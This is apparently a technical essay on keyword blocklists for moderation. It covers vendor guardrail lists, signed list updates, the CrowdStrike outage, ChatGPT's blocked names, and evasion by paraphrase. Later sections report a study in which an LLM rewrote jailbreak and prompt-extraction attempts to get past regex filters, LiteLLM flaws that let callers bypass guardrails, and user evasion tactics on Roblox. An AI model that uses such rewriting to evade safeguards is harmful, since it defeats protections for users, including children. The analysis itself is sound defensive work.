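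Azure's lists can only add matches, and don't change the classifiers' scores. A customer can have up to 10,000 terms across all lists, and each term can be up to 128 characters long. That is just enough for the 10,000 keywords in China's standard, but not for Thorn's list of 37,000. Each request can add at most 100 terms, so uploading all 10,000 takes at least 100 requests. If the connection fails after 40 full requests, the filter has only 4,000 terms, and the customer may not notice that the rest are missing.

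The application can also set Azure to stop checking a text as soon as it matches a list. The response then leaves out the classifiers' scores, so the operator can't see whether the classifiers would have flagged the text.

Amazon Bedrock combines two word lists. The customer writes one, which can hold up to 10,000 items of up to three words each, and AWS matches these items exactly. The list can therefore include "above face value" but not "make it worth my while". AWS manages the other list, which covers profanity, and only AWS can edit it. According to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords*, profanity is the only kind of managed list so far. A customer who objects to one word on the profanity list has to switch off the whole list or have its matches logged without blocking.

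Classmethod's *I tried implementing a dynamic content filter using generative AI*, a developer's blog post, describes a policy change in Bedrock as a version update. If that is right, an application presumably keeps the old custom list until its developer moves it to the new version, which would make the custom list easy to keep fixed and test. But the combination of the custom list and AWS's profanity list can still change whenever AWS updates the latter.

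LiteLLM gives the customer the most freedom. A file with a new category name adds a category, while a file for a built-in category replaces that category's keywords. If a customer replaces a built-in category of 200 keywords with a file of two, the filter uses only those two for that category and leaves the other categories unchanged.

Every keyword in these files has a severity, and every category has a threshold. When a category's threshold is "high", the filter ignores its keywords of medium and low severity. An overlay can therefore load without error and have no effect because its keywords are all below the threshold.

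LiteLLM's administration screen can also show a different list of categories from the one the filter applies. When LiteLLM runs as separate services, one service checks the requests and another supplies the list on the screen, and each needs its own copy of the file. If only the second service has the file, the screen shows a category that the filter doesn't apply. If the operator loads a category from elsewhere on the server, the filter applies it, but it doesn't appear on the screen.

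## Protecting the list against tampering and faulty updates

An operator who isn't sure which list is running will also struggle to notice that somebody has changed it. Most people who could change the marketplace's list would mean no harm, but staff can make mistakes, such as exporting half a file. An insider can also do damage on purpose. For example, a moderator whose brother sells overpriced tickets would only have to delete "above face value" from the list to help him. Someone who breaks into the storage that holds the servers' overlays can swap the file without touching the filter.

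Outsiders may also have legitimate access. A company that sells one filter to several marketplaces may let each customer upload a list. The caller (the application or user that sends text to the filter) can sometimes send settings with the text. If the marketplace imports a list of code words from a fans' association, whoever maintains that list can change what the marketplace blocks.

| What goes wrong | Example | Main control |
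|---|---|---|
| Entries disappear | An overlay removes "above face value" | A protected core that no overlay can remove |
| An exception is too broad | "ticket" becomes an exception | A second person's approval |
| An old version returns | Servers go back from version 13 to 12 | Version numbers in a signed file |
| Updates don't arrive | Version 14 never reaches the servers | An expiry date in a signed file |
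| The filter blocks ordinary words | A customer adds "seat" | A trial on recent messages |
| The program crashes | A record lacks a field | Format checks, in the matching program too |
| A pattern stalls the matcher | The slow price pattern | A linear-time engine or a time limit |
| Touts get hold of the list | Someone copies it from an app | Matching on the server |

### Limiting what each source can change

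The cheapest protection is a merge rule that gives each source only the rights it needs. The operator marks some base entries as a core, C, that no overlay may remove. If B is the base list, R the overlay's removals and A its additions, the effective list is

E = C ∪ (B \ R) ∪ A

The core entries stay whatever R contains. An overlay could still disable one of them by changing its action to "log", raising the category's threshold or adding an exception, so the protection has to cover the whole record and the settings that affect it. It makes more sense to give each country its own core than to use one for all of them. A single core would contain little more than "scalp", because one country allows a 10% markup and one customer runs charity auctions. Where the law bans all markups, a country's core can include "above face value".

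Customers and outside maintainers usually need only the right to add entries. If they can't add exceptions, they can't lower recall, but they can still make the site unusable by adding entries that flag harmless text. An entry for "seat", for example, might flag half of all adverts. The program should therefore test each new overlay on last week's 10,000 messages before loading it. Version 13 flagged 132 of them, so the program could hold any overlay that raises the count above 200 until somebody reviews it.

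Limits on size and format catch other accidents. A limit on the total number of entries can miss large deletions. LINE's version 22 was longer than version 21 even though it had dropped 40% of the old terms. A rule that holds any update removing more than a tenth of the entries until someone confirms it would have delayed that version, but the delay is minor compared with the benefit of catching a half-exported file. The operator can also accept only plain words from outsiders and let only its own staff add patterns.

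Two-person approval is the main defence against an insider. The system has to enforce it, since a moderator with direct access to the storage can bypass a form that asks for a colleague's name. It works less well against mistakes, because a reviewer who is used to routine changes may approve a faulty one without reading it.

Secrecy is the hardest property to protect. Encrypting a list on a user's own device only delays a determined reader, as LINE's fixed key and Apple's decrypted override files show. A list on the server is safer, though touts can still work out entries by posting test adverts.

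### Settings that callers can override

These protections don't help if the sender of a text can switch off the filter, and some products allow this by design. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes filters whose settings a developer can send with a request. The filter for hate, abuse and profanity is a classifier with a threshold between 0 and 1, and setting the threshold to 1 disables it. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrails* explains how a request can turn individual checks on or off.

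Being able to switch off a check is convenient for a developer testing an application, but the operator should take that right away from everyone else. LiteLLM controls this with a permission. If an operator withdraws it from a team, the gateway returns an error when the team tries to switch off a check.

Other overrides were bugs. Three advisories about LiteLLM describe different ones:

- DepScope, a site that collects known software bugs, lists a flaw in the function that updates the gateway's configuration. The function didn't check for an administrator's role, so any logged-in user could change the settings. Version 1.83.0 fixed this.
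- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) concerns safety rules that customers write as program code. The function for testing such a rule checked the code and confined what it could do, but the functions that created and updated rules in production didn't apply the same protection.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* describes a flaw that let a caller get past the checks on one of the gateway's interfaces. Administrators would believe that their blocklist was active while no validation ran. Red Hat gives it a preliminary severity of 4.3 out of 10, since it doesn't let an attacker run code or steal data.

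A blocklist that silently blocks nothing is one of the worst failures for whoever runs the filter, even though a low score is fair in a general ranking of software flaws.

The server should choose the list, and a request should at most be able to add checks to it. Permission to use the service shouldn't include permission to configure it. Every change should pass through the same validation, whichever screen or program it comes from. Rules should be data that the filter reads instead of code that it runs.

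### Importing entries that several sources share

An operator can depend less on any one outside maintainer by importing only entries that appear on several lists. The best evidence on this practice concerns domains (internet addresses), not words. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, studied Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers whose moderators can block other servers entirely. Many start from a shared list.

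Some shared resources use a consensus rule. Seirdy Tier-0 requires a domain to appear on at least 15 of 27 source lists. CARIAD requires 51% agreement and a manual review. The Bad Space, a searchable directory, includes a server if at least two communities have flagged it independently.

Suppose the marketplace imports from three lists, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly including some ordinary word. If it imported everything, the chance of getting the bad entry would be 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). If two lists must agree and their errors are independent, the chance falls to

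3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

But if one maintainer copies another's list, those two always agree, and the chance goes back up to 2%. So it matters whether maintainers work independently, which is hard to check on Mastodon. Seirdy Tier-0 doesn't name its 27 sources. Zhang and colleagues found that of 1,807 servers with at least ten active users, only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Maintainers can also agree because they share a bias. The maintainers of CARIAD acknowledge a bias towards the perspectives of the Global North, and those of another list, Garden Fence, acknowledge a bias towards English.

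Requiring sources to agree on an entry is harder for word lists than for domain lists, because a forbidden idea can have dozens of spellings. A rule that required both TOM-Skype and Sina UC to list a term would have discarded 97% of their terms. For words, it is probably better to also import terms found in only one source, but send their matches to review and let only shared terms block anything automatically.

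A consensus rule can also let one source delete an entry. If a domain is on exactly 15 of the 27 lists and one maintainer drops it, the domain no longer qualifies. An operator should keep such an entry until somebody has reviewed the removal.

### Why a signature isn't enough

A server should load a list only if its digital signature is valid. In practice, the approvers sign a manifest, a small file that contains the list's digest, size, version number and expiry date. The server needs the version number and expiry date because signatures don't expire by themselves. The signature on version 12 is still as valid as when the marketplace released it, so somebody who controls the storage could serve that version again, and the filter would lose its entry for "wristband".

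The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending files the server already has, so the server never detects newer ones. The Update Framework is a public specification, begun in 2009, for delivering updates safely. It does not depend on what the delivered file contains, so it suits a word list as well as a program. It uses four small signed files.

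| File | Contents | Who might sign it at the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that are valid for the other files | Two of three directors |
| Targets | The digest and size of each list | Two of three list approvers |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current targets file | The release manager |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the current snapshot | A server, automatically, every hour |

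The keys for the first three should be offline, where someone who breaks into a server can't reach them.

Suppose a marketplace server is running version 13 and looks for an update. It goes through these steps:

1. It records the time and uses it for all expiry checks in this round, so that a file can't expire halfway through.
2. It brings its root file up to date. The first copy came with the software. If the server has root file 4, it asks for number 5, and accepts it only if enough of the keys in file 4 and enough of the keys in file 5 have signed it. Once there is no higher number, it checks the expiry date.
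3. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature. If the file's version number is lower than that of the timestamp file it already has, the server rejects it and reports a possible rollback. If the numbers are equal, there is nothing new and the round ends. If the new file has expired, the server rejects it and reports a possible freeze.
4. It downloads the snapshot file and compares its digest with the one in the timestamp file. It also checks the signature and expiry date, and rejects any snapshot that gives an older version of the targets file than the last snapshot did.
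5. It checks the targets file's signature and expiry date, and makes sure that its version number matches the snapshot.
6. It downloads the list, stopping at the size given in the targets file, and compares the digest. Only now can the filter load it.

An attacker who serves last month's files fails at step 3. The old timestamp file might have the number 410, while the server, after a month of hourly signing, has number 1,130. An attacker who combines the newest timestamp file with an old snapshot fails at step 4, because the digests differ.

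To withhold version 14, the attacker must also block the newer timestamp files, which would lead the server to it. If each timestamp file is valid for 24 hours, the last one the server received expires within a day and the operator gets an alarm. But under the specification, a timestamp file with the same version number as the current one ends the update round before the expiry check, so an attacker can keep resending the same file without causing an error at that step. The program should therefore also check in every round whether its current timestamp file has expired.

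Requiring two signatures out of three guards against a stolen key. If each approver has a 5% chance of losing a key to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If any one of the three could sign alone, the chance that a thief could sign would be 14%. The timestamp key is easier to steal because it has to be online, but a thief who has only that key can't sign a new list. The thief can keep declaring an old snapshot current, or issue a timestamp file with a very high version number so that genuine ones look old. Servers recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files after the directors replace the key through a new root file.

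These rules also affect the operator's own rollbacks. To return to version 12, the operator has to reissue its contents under a higher number, because the servers refuse any number lower than the current one.

Developers have made mistakes in the checks themselves. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU65785* describes a version of the framework in the Go programming language whose faulty rollback checks let an attacker push older software onto clients. Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888* reports that another client, tough, stored the wrong timestamp data after a snapshot rollback and could then refuse its next update until someone cleared the cache. An operator should test for both problems by serving an old file to a test server, and then a good one.

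Whether a word list needs all these protections depends on where it runs. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from Sigstore, a project that signs open-source software, calls the constant re-signing that expiry dates require by far the most controversial part of The Update Framework (TUF), because it addresses a narrow threat. A marketplace with ten servers could get most of the benefit from a screen showing which version each server runs. Expiry dates are worth the trouble for an app on a million phones, which can't rely on such a screen.

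### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

Signatures can't stop a company from distributing its own faulty update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

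The CrowdStrike update closely resembled an overlay. The company's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and compares activity on them with patterns, many of which CrowdStrike delivers between software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these patterns are configuration data, not code.

The fault had been there since February, when version 7.11 of the software introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, in part because every pattern until then had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program didn't need to look up the missing value. On 19 July the company released two new patterns, one of which required a particular value in that field. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its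 data and crashed. This part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike's validator passed the new patterns because they agreed with the definition, which also had 21 fields. But the definition described the program incorrectly, and the validator never tried the patterns in the program itself. The development tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, so they couldn't reveal the fault. A separate stress test couldn't reveal it either, because its pattern was designed to match any value.

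The company's report, dated 6 August, lists these repairs.

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| The program checks how many values it has before reading one | Added 25 July |
| The build tool compares the number of values with the definition | In use from 27 July |
| Both the check and the missing 21st value reach older versions of the software | Due by 9 August |
| The validator rejects patterns that use more fields than the program supplies | Due by 19 August |

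As a stopgap, CrowdStrike made the validator accept only wildcards in the 21st field. The company also created tests that put a specific value in every field, began testing each new pattern before release, and introduced staged releases. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these updates.

The check inside the program is the most valuable of these changes, because it also protects against mistakes that the validator misses. A word-list filter needs the same check. Suppose the marketplace adds a field for distance conditions to its entry records, and the validator supports it but three of the ten servers run older software that doesn't. An entry that passes validation may then crash those three servers, or match everywhere because they ignore the condition. Each matching program should check a list's format itself and reject any list it can't fully read.

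### Failing open, failing closed or keeping the last good list

A program that rejects a list still has to handle the next message, and The Update Framework leaves how to do so up to the application. The program can fail open, which means letting text through unchecked after an error, fail closed, which means blocking it, or keep using the last list that worked.

Suppose version 13 blocks every message it flags, and the servers can't load it for a day. About 1,430 messages arrive on an average day, and 29 of them break the rule.

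| On that day | Violations that get through | Innocent messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Version 13 works normally | 15 | 5 |
| Fail open | 29 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 1,400 |
| Use version 12 instead | 16 | 9 |

Version 12 is clearly the best substitute. Failing closed would shut the marketplace to prevent 15 violations that get through on a normal day anyway. But for a category in which a single miss does grave harm, such as child sexual abuse material, a service could reasonably hold uploads in a queue until that part of the filter works again, while it checks everything else with the old list. A delay also affects sellers much less than a rejection, since a seller whose advert appears two hours late may not notice.

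A new server has no last good list to fall back on, so the software should include one. It should be close to the current list, because a short emergency list like the 50 terms in LINE's app lets through almost as much harmful text as having no filter. The program should also build the new list separately and switch only after it passes its tests, so that an error halfway through leaves the old list in use.

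If a faulty list crashes the program, the program may restart, load the same list and crash again. To prevent this, the program should write a note to disk before it first tries a new list and delete the note once the list has run safely for a few minutes. If it finds the note when it starts, it should go back to the previous list. A remote rollback can't be the only remedy, because a program that keeps crashing may never run long enough to download it.

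The operator must also decide how long the old list may stay in use. If version 12 expired yesterday, the filter should keep using it rather than refuse all adverts, since an old list catches far more than no list. But the expiry must alert someone. Otherwise an attacker can block updates and wait for the touts to adopt words that the old list doesn't contain.

### ChatGPT's blocked names

An entry that works can also block too much. In late 2024, users discovered that OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped working when it encountered the name "David Mayer". In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat when the name appeared anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

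Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also caused the error. That prompt didn't contain the name in its normal order, so something was probably checking the answer as well. OpenAI hasn't published the mechanism, but a fixed list of names would explain the behaviour.

The likely reasons were legal. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI hard-coded Brian Hood's name after he threatened to sue for defamation over false statements ChatGPT had produced about him. OpenAI said internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. That name worked again by Tuesday 3 December, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several others still caused the error, including that of Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

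Protecting people from false claims is a good reason to have such entries, but the action attached to them caused trouble. Many people can share a name, and the filter couldn't tell which David Mayer a user meant. Ending the whole conversation made each false alarm as disruptive as possible, and strangers could cause one deliberately. If the marketplace's chat assistant worked this way, a seller could put a listed name in an advert, and any buyer whose search returned that advert would lose the conversation. Withholding the single answer, or leaving the advert out of the results, would have enforced the same rule with much less disruption. Before release, an operator should test both whether an entry matches and how its action affects the rest of the session.

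The distinctive error also revealed which names were on the list. After seeing it for one name, users could try others, and they had found at least six within days. A forum discussion, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, brings up the redactor's dilemma, in which visibly hiding something draws attention to it. An operator can avoid this by using one general message for several kinds of refusal. But users then lose the clear explanation that a word list can provide, so a general message makes sense for private names and very little sense for a phrase like "above face value".

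### How much check phrases can prove

After every load, the operator wants to know that the right list is in force. A check phrase is the obvious test, but its power depends on how entries go missing. If a fault drops a share d of the entries at random, testing k random entries finds at least one missing with probability

1 − (1 − d)^k

If an overlay has dropped 5% of a 10,000-entry list and the operator tests 60 random entries, the probability of finding at least one missing entry is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Sending 60 test messages takes little time, so this is a good way to catch a partly loaded file.

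An insider who removes one chosen entry is much harder to catch. The chance that the missing entry is among the 60 checked is 60 / 10,000, or 0.6%. Checking a new random sample every day would raise the chance of finding it to only about 17% after a month. The chance would never rise if the operator checked the same 60 every day, and an insider who knew which entries they were would avoid removing them. The operator would have to check 9,500 entries to reach 95% in one test.

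Testing all 10,000 entries is feasible, but it wouldn't reveal an added entry or an exception that cancels hits only in longer messages. Comparing digests detects all of these changes. The release system combines the base list with the overlays for each country, computes the digest of the result and stores it with the signed manifest. Each server reports the digest of the list it has loaded, which is compared with the stored one. A mismatch doesn't show what has changed, so the operator has to compare the lists to find out.

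The expected digest must be stored where people who can edit the list can't change it. Otherwise, a moderator could edit the overlay and update the digest to match, and the check would not detect the change.

A matching digest shows that the right list is in memory, but not that the program applies it to messages. In the LiteLLM flaw that Red Hat describes, no check ran on the affected requests, so even a correct list would not have helped. The marketplace can detect such a failure only by sending test messages through the whole system. It should send a check phrase such as "violet lantern thirteen" through its website, its phone app and every other route that messages take, and confirm each time that the filter blocks it. The phrase should be in the overlay, because a phrase in the base list would still be blocked if the overlay had failed to load, and it should change with each version.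 The marketplace should also send an ordinary advert along the same routes and confirm that it gets through, since a filter that blocks everything would pass the first test.

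## Why paraphrased text gets past a word list

Even if every server has the right list and the filter blocks the check phrase on every route, the marketplace will still let through "two spare seats, make it worth my while". Its rule prohibits overpricing however a seller words it, but the filter blocks only the wordings on its list, and a seller can express the same meaning in a great many ways.

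### Counting the wordings

Suppose an advert has five slots, each with six possible wordings. The operator has listed three of the six wordings for each slot, and the filter flags any message that contains a listed wording.

| Slot | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Action | scalping, reselling, touting | offering, passing on, parting with |
| Item | a ticket, a seat, a pass | a place, a spot, a stub |
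| Comparison | above, over, in excess of | north of, beyond, upwards of |
| Usual price | face value, the printed price, the list price | what I paid, the box-office rate, the number on it |
| Buyer | the highest bidder, the best offer, the top bid | the keenest fan, whoever wants it most, a generous soul |

Choosing one wording from each slot gives a sentence such as "Scalping a ticket above face value for the highest bidder". There are 6^5 = 7,776 such sentences. The filter misses a sentence only if none of its five wordings is on the list, which is true of 3^5 = 243 sentences, or 3.1%. The operator's 15 entries therefore seem to work very well.

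But the 3.1% applies to a seller who picks wordings at random. A seller trying to get past the filter needs only one of the 243 sentences, such as "Passing on a place north of what I paid for the keenest fan", and can use it in every advert.

A seller who has never seen the list can find such a sentence by trial and error. If the filter reports only that it blocked the message, and the seller picks new wordings at random each time, this takes 32 attempts on average. If the filter also shows which entry matched, each block rules out at least one of the 15 entries, so a methodical seller needs at most 16 attempts. Showing the entry helps honest sellers, and the marketplace may well decide that this outweighs the risk of easier evasion.

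A real list would also miss more than 3.1% of the sentences. A ticket site can't block "a ticket" or "a seat", and "over" is too common to block. Without the entries for the item and the comparison, the filter misses 6 × 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 972 sentences, or 12.5%.

The operator could instead cover one slot completely. Six entries for the usual price would catch all 7,776 sentences, which is better than 15 entries spread over five slots. But sellers can always invent a seventh way to refer to the price, which creates 6^4 = 1,296 new sentences that the six-entry filter misses. Sellers can also abandon the sentence pattern.

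How much this lowers recall depends on how many sellers word their adverts to get past the filter. If a fifth of violating sellers do so and always succeed, while the rest pick wordings at random, the 15-entry list has a recall of 0.8 × 96.9%, or about 78%. If half do, recall is about 48%. The share is likely to grow once sellers see their adverts blocked, so the list's recall may never be higher than it was in a trial.

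### What each common word costs

The obvious response is to add more words to the list. In an ordinary week, the marketplace's original five entries flag 150 messages, of which 90 are violations, and miss another 110 violations. Suppose the operator reads some of the missed violations and adds four terms from them. Each row below counts only messages that no earlier entry had flagged.

| Entry | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision of the whole list | Recall |
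|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 90 | 60 | 60% | 45% |
| + "worth my while" | 3 | 2 | 60% | 46.5% |
| + "best offer" | 12 | 43 | 50% | 52.5% |
| + "cash" | 10 | 310 | 22% | 57.5% |
| + "spare" | 15 | 1,170 | 8% | 65% |

Adding an entry lowers the list's precision when its new flags are less precise than the existing ones. "Worth my while" doesn't lower precision, since three of its five new flags are correct, but it catches very few violations. "Cash" raises 31 false alarms for each extra violation it catches, and "spare" raises 78.

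After all four additions, the filter flags 1,715 messages a week and still misses 70 violations. Those 70 will be even harder to catch because innocent sellers use most of the same words all the time. Conditions can help a little. For example, the operator could require "spare" and "worth" to appear close together, but that covers only one more wording, and a seller can avoid it by rephrasing again.

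### Four kinds of missed text

Missed messages don't all need the same repair.

| Kind | Marketplace example | Can the operator repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "sc4lp" | Largely, through normalisation |
| New euphemism | "wristband" | Yes, but only after somebody notices it |
| Implicit content | "make it worth my while" | Not by adding terms |
| Meaning spread over several messages | "Face value's £45." Then: "I'd want double that." | Not by adding terms |

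Altered spelling is the easiest disguise to handle. The listed word is still there, and the writer can change it only so much before readers stop recognising it. A single rule that converts digits back to letters also works for every entry on the list, whereas a new entry covers only one spelling.

With a new euphemism, the operator's speed matters more than the length of the list. Suppose touts start using "wristband", the operator takes d days to add it, and the touts take another s days to notice and switch to a different word. If they use the word equally often every day, the share of its uses that get through is

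d / (d + s)

If the operator takes 14 days and the touts take two, 88% get through. If the operator takes one day, the share falls to 33%. Weekly updates, which China's standard suggests for keyword libraries, would add an average delay of three and a half days after somebody notices the word.

The operator can't repair implicit content this way, because the message contains no telling term to add.

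When the meaning is spread over several messages, each one can be harmless by itself. A seller may state the face value in one message and ask for double in another. The program can join consecutive messages before matching, which catches a listed word split between two messages. It still misses this seller, because the joined text contains no listed term.

Joining messages also makes combination entries less precise. Suppose an entry requires two ordinary words, each of which appears independently in 5% of innocent messages. Both words appear in 0.25% of single messages. In a block of ten messages, each word has a 40% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.95^10), so the operator would have to review about 16% of innocent blocks.

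### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

The best measurements of how much implicit content a real filter misses come from Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat. Its AutoMod tool holds suspicious comments for the streamer or a moderator to approve or reject. Twitch says AutoMod uses machine learning, so it isn't purely a word list, though streamers can add their own.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up private streams. One automated account sent comments to the chat, another read the chat as a viewer would, and a third collected AutoMod's records of which comments it had held back and why. The researchers used more than 107,000 English comments from four datasets and set the filters for discrimination to their maximum level. Across all experiments, they sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025.

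| Dataset | Hateful messages it contains | Recall | Innocent messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts that every annotator found offensive | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate written by a language model | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

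The overall recall of 22% depends on how the researchers mixed the datasets, so the rows for single datasets are more informative. Real Twitch chat may also contain a larger share of crude insults than the mix did. Even among the SBIC posts, which every annotator had found offensive, AutoMod missed four out of five.

AutoMod had its highest recall on DynaHate, but it flagged the same share of innocent messages as of hateful ones, so a flag on this dataset didn't help show whether a message was hateful. Swearing may explain this. The researchers used a language model to look for swear words, and it found them in nearly 73% of the innocent DynaHate messages that AutoMod had flagged. In three of the datasets, it found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed.

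To test this reliance on particular words, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and checked by hand that none contained a slur. They then replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod caught all 110, as it should have, because Twitch forbids hateful slurs. A slur was therefore enough to trigger the filter in these messages, but AutoMod may also use other signals, since it caught a few implicitly hateful messages without any replacement.

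The reverse test used 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. The language model GPT-4o wrote harmless sentences around them, such as educational or supportive statements, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at the medium setting and 98.5% at the maximum.

Raising the filter from medium to maximum increased recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 6.31% to 6.42%, but added nine percentage points of false alarms on a separate set of harmless sentences. Those sentences all contained phrases likely to cause false alarms, so a streamer would see far fewer in ordinary chat than the 98.5% measured there.

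Altered spelling got past AutoMod more often than one might expect from a trained model. Shukla and colleagues took 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod always caught in their normal form, and had GPT-4o alter each in six simple ways that left it readable to people. Some alterations cut recall from 100% to 4% or less. Across all six, AutoMod caught 17% of the altered phrases. However, it caught certain very common slurs in all but one of the altered forms. Twitch had evidently fixed this weakness for the words it cared about most, which suggests that it could do so for others.

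The audit also found no sign that AutoMod considers the surrounding conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 innocent messages. Changing the order made no difference. A filter that judges each message separately can't follow a meaning spread over several messages. The audit didn't directly test whether AutoMod can, because the messages were unrelated to one another.

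Some messages never reached AutoMod. Most of these contained specific slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch drops them earlier using a blocklist. In SBIC and DynaHate together, this early step accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims. A blocklist protects a group less when that group's abusers rely less on well-known slurs, even if whoever wrote the list meant to treat everyone equally.

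### Eight patterns against rewritten prompts

Developers also use word lists to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a language model ignore its rules. Maiorano (2026) tested a small filter of this kind in May 2026 for *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*. The filter had eight regular expressions for phrases from published jailbreaks, and any match triggered a fixed refusal.

The tests ran against small stand-in servers instead of a real application. The undefended server repeated prompts and revealed its secrets on request. A scanner sent it a fixed set of 17 probes, six of them jailbreaks, and recorded 12 jailbreak findings. A finding is an instance of vulnerable behaviour, and one probe can lead to several. With the eight patterns in place, jailbreak findings fell to zero.

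Most of the jailbreak probes used well-known tricks that the filter had patterns for, so this result shows little about other prompts, even though a company could report it as complete protection against jailbreaks. Maiorano therefore tried a wider set of 60 prompts and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write five paraphrases of each.

| Prompts | Original wording blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
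|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Attempts to extract the hidden instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Three categories the patterns don't address | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |

Widening the set of jailbreaks lowered the filter's block rate more than paraphrasing did. The filter stopped every jailbreak in the fixed set but only a fifth of those in the wider set. Paraphrasing then cut that share by three quarters.

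The drop from 20% to 5% is uncertain because the 20% figure comes from only 20 original jailbreaks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 42%. The paper's significance test gives p = 0.04, but it wrongly treats the five paraphrases of each prompt as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value implies.

Maiorano also told the paraphraser to avoid the original prompt's trigger words, so a large drop was almost certain for a filter that looks only for such words. The test does show that an ordinary language model can do the rewriting automatically and cheaply. It is less clear whether the rewritten prompts would still work as attacks, because the stand-in servers couldn't show this and the check for preserved intent covered only 15 of the 300 paraphrases.

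The block rates didn't change when the same patterns screened prompts for a real Gemini model. Maiorano takes this to mean that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in this set-up. But the measuring program recognised refusals mainly by one fixed phrase, so it would have missed refusals worded differently. An earlier version wrongly counted some replies as refusals, because it searched for "I'm sorry" and one of the stand-in servers included those words in its standard reply. Filters that search for phrases to recognise attacks make the same two kinds of error.

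The paper concludes that a company reporting its results on a fixed set of prompts has measured "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage". It contrasts the patterns with limits on how many requests a user can send and how long the answers can be. Rewording a prompt doesn't get around these limits because they don't depend on the text. The marketplace could add a control of this kind by making sellers enter the price in a separate field and taking payment itself. A seller could still ask for extra money in a message, but would have to collect it outside the site.

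### What Roblox users do after a block

In both experiments, researchers or a language model did the rewriting. A study of Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, followed users who rewrote their own messages. Roblox's filter replaces blocked parts of a chat message with hash marks, so the sender knows at once that they didn't get through.

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the chat window in four popular games for 336 hours during 2024 and 2025. Roblox offers no way to download chat, so they extracted the text from the video with character recognition, which produced 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked part or all of 88,273 of these messages, or 4.3%.

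The researchers then selected 94 users whose messages Roblox had masked before, and read 12,612 messages to see what these users did next. Many tried again by changing the spelling, using substitute words, rearranging the sentence or testing several versions until one got through. The most common method in the sample was to split the content across several short messages, which is one of the problems that adding terms to the list can't fix.

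The study can't show how often such attempts succeed. The researchers chose users with many masked messages because they wanted to find as many methods as possible, and they stopped reading when further users revealed nothing new. Most people whose messages Roblox masks once may give up or stop swearing.

To find harmful conversations that had got through, the team divided the messages into blocks of 50 and had a language model pick out suspicious ones. People then reviewed 440 of its findings and confirmed 322. The confirmed cases included attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes, threats and requests for personal information. Often the danger was clear only from the whole exchange, not from any single message. In an earlier test, the language model had found only 71% of the unsafe conversations that people had identified, so it probably missed others here too.

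Roblox's filter also does more than match a word list. Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* (2026) reports that the filter masks isolated swear words well and sometimes masks whole phrases, but that its decisions seem to depend little on the user's past behavior.

Roblox has changed the filter since the researchers made their recordings. ARY News' *Roblox launches AI chat filter to rephrase offensive language* (2026) dates the company's announcement to 5 March 2026. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) explains that the old system combined rules that let the company block new content within minutes in response to world events with small, specialised models that checked the chat in real time. Roblox says these models are very good at finding listed words but not at recognising terms that are still evolving.

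The third part of the new system is a much larger model that can take more context into account. It receives the messages that the specialised models are unsure about. The company says the filter now handles altered spelling better, and that missed messages in which someone shares or asks for personal information have become 20 times rarer.

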